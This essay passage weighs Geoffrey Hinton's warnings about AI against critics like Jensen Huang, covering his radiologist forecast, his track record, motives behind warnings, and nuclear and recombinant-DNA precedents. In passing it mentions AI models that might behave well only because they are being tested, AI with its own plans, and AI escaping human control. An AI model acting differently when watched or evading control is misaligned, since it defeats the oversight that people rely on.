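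The calculation also assumes that the listener would have heard about the inventor whether or not he was alarmed. Journalists have good reason to prefer a Nobel laureate who fears extinction to one who thinks things will probably be all right. Tech Brew (2025) reported that O'Donovan and colleagues had already complained that the range of researchers' views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including people who promote AI as well as those who fear it. In a field with many thousands of researchers, a reporter can always find some who are terrified, so the existence of frightened experts proves little. Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss on these grounds because they were already famous when they became alarmed.

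### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his best-known prediction about the effects of his own technology in November 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten, which have now passed.

Hospitals still want radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. Training a radiologist in America takes about nine years from the start of medical school, so if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, patients would be feeling the effects about now. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and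 had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia often uses this example. In remarks that the Chinese news site ifeng reported in September 2026, he said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. That overstates what Hinton said, though it is a natural reading of his advice to stop training them. Huang explained Hinton's mistake by distinguishing a job's tasks from its purpose. He said that AI can now do the task of reading scans at a superhuman level, but that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients. He argued that faster reading lets a hospital treat more people, so the hospital needs more doctors.

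Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan, and software cuts this to five. A hospital that does 1,000 scans a week then needs half as many radiologist hours. But if cheaper, quicker scans lead doctors to order 2,500 a week, it needs 25% more hours than before. Nobody can work out which will happen by studying the neural network, because the number of scans depends on doctors, patients and insurers.

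Hinton was therefore wrong about the profession, but roughly right about the technology if Huang is right about superhuman reading. This is good evidence that an inventor can understand a system and still misjudge its effects. It weakens Hinton's employment forecasts more than his fears about loss of control, because people remained in charge throughout and a hospital can hire more radiologists when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

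### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

Huang dismissed all of Hinton's predictions on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast on 23 September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as adding, of people who predict catastrophe, "Their track record is horrible." He also thought such predictions did harm, because young people who expect AI to take their jobs may decide not to go to college.

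Some of Hinton's predictions are old enough to check.

| Date | What Hinton expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1970s | Neural networks will learn to do complicated things | Right, after about forty years |
| 2015 | No AI as intelligent as people before 2070 | He dropped this estimate in 2023 |
| 2016 | Neural networks will do better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | Partly right about reading scans |
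| 2016 | Hospitals will not need new radiologists | Wrong |
| 2023 | An even chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |

Huang was wrong to say "all", since Hinton was right about neural networks when most of the field thought he was wasting his time. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that these networks run on, so its business depends on Hinton having been right. Hinton's 2015 estimate also looks wrong, but in that case he expected progress to be slower than it has been.

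Other worried forecasters have done reasonably well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covered a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Test scores a year ahead are much easier to predict than the fate of humanity, but a group with a "horrible" record should have gotten those wrong too.

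Huang's complaint about the 10% is better. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said on the podcast. Hinton largely agrees, and had told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess". On 21 October, El País quoted him in a headline as saying that there was a 1% chance of AI destroying us. The headline didn't specify over what period, so the 1% may not be comparable with the 10%, but Hinton could not have moved so easily between the two figures if he had calculated either.

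Constantin reports that Hinton told The Guardian he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. In the same reply, he compared AI to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that people had recently dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents talking to each other, "and it's all happened".

Hinton's bus comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10% is a small risk. Hardly anyone would board a bus with even a 1% chance of crashing, so his argument holds even if his estimate is ten times too high. It fails if the risk is near Andrew Ng's one in 10 million, because people do board real buses, whose chance of a fatal crash on any trip is far below one in a million. The comparison also oversimplifies the choice. A passenger who stays off the bus is safe and can take the next one, but a country that gives up AI also gives up its medical benefits and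 will still suffer if another country's AI gets out of control.

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang told CBS there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030. His estimate of zero is no better grounded than Hinton's 10%, and it is bolder, because someone who is certain that a thing can't happen has no reason to look for signs of it. Hinton's estimate also covered thirty years, whereas a catastrophe in 2040 would not contradict what Huang told CBS. In practice, Huang is more cautious than his estimate suggests. He had said in August that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and he told Klein that a laboratory without control of its AI shouldn't release it.

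### Who gains from a warning

*‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang has also said AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must have ulterior reasons. People who say this usually suspect, as Ng does, that the warnings are meant either as publicity, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, or as a way to get rules that keep out competitors. A safety licence that cost $10 million, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $20 million.

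The suspicion about competitors best fits the heads of large companies, who have businesses to protect. Some have proposed rules that their companies could afford more easily than a small rival could. They also risk little by calling for a joint slowdown if it never happens, and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But an agency able to block a model would also threaten the large companies, because they build the models it would be most likely to block. Selfish motives explain part of what the heads of these companies ask for, but probably not all of it.

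Employees are in a different position, since many presumably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. Even so, 1,386 people at the leading companies have now signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to set the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He said that many executives toned down their fears in the press and were more frightened in private, which is the opposite of what the publicity theory predicts. Outsiders can't check this claim, but Coxon had already given up his job when he made it.

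The charge hardly fits Hinton, who has no company to shield from competitors and wants rules that would apply to Google as well. He gets attention for his warnings and may enjoy it, but a Nobel laureate doesn't need to invent a catastrophe to get interviews. Bengio has more at stake, because LawZero depends on governments that take his warnings seriously. But he founded it after he began to warn, so its funding can't explain why he changed his mind.

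People who reject the warnings have financial interests too. Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, and LeCun is raising money for a rival approach. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss someone, few people would be left on either side. Such an interest is a reason to check someone's claims against other evidence, but it doesn't make the claims wrong.

### Physicists and biologists

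Other Nobel laureates warned about their own discoveries before Hinton did, as *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates* observes. Frédéric Joliot spoke of explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture, ten years before the first atomic bomb. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria, and it did. People remember these warnings because they came true, so they give only limited support for trusting inventors' warnings in general.

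The usual comparison is with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They expected an arms race, and thought Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years. Their standing as scientists did not persuade the government, which used the bomb in August. But their forecast was right, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Inventors can therefore sometimes foresee the political effects of their work.

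The comparison fails because the physicists knew more about the danger of the bomb than Hinton knows about the danger of AI. They could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release, and they confirmed it with a test in July 1945. Nobody doubted that dropping it would kill people. Hinton has no theory for calculating the chance that people will lose control of AI, and no test has produced a lasting loss of control. AI may also be harder to limit because, unlike a bomb, it can have plans of its own and is useful for everyday work such as writing letters and diagnosing cancer. One expert thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

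Biologists had more success in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up a gene for cancer or for antibiotic resistance and spread outside the laboratory. Scientists largely complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. For the riskier experiments, these included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

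The feared epidemics never came, and governments relaxed the rules over the following years. The biologists' worst fears were probably exaggerated, but their caution did little harm and gave them time to learn how serious the risks were. This is perhaps the most useful precedent for people who take Hinton seriously without believing his numbers. In their letter of 13 October 2026, scientists called for a similar kind of caution when they demanded containment.

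But biologists could learn about the danger in small, safe steps, by testing whether weakened bacteria survived in sewage or in an animal's gut. A capable AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave well because it is being tested. The biologists also had less to lose by waiting. Most of them worked at universities on government grants, and an agency could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. The companies that build the most advanced AI have their own money and impatient investors, and each fears that a rival will carry on if it stops.
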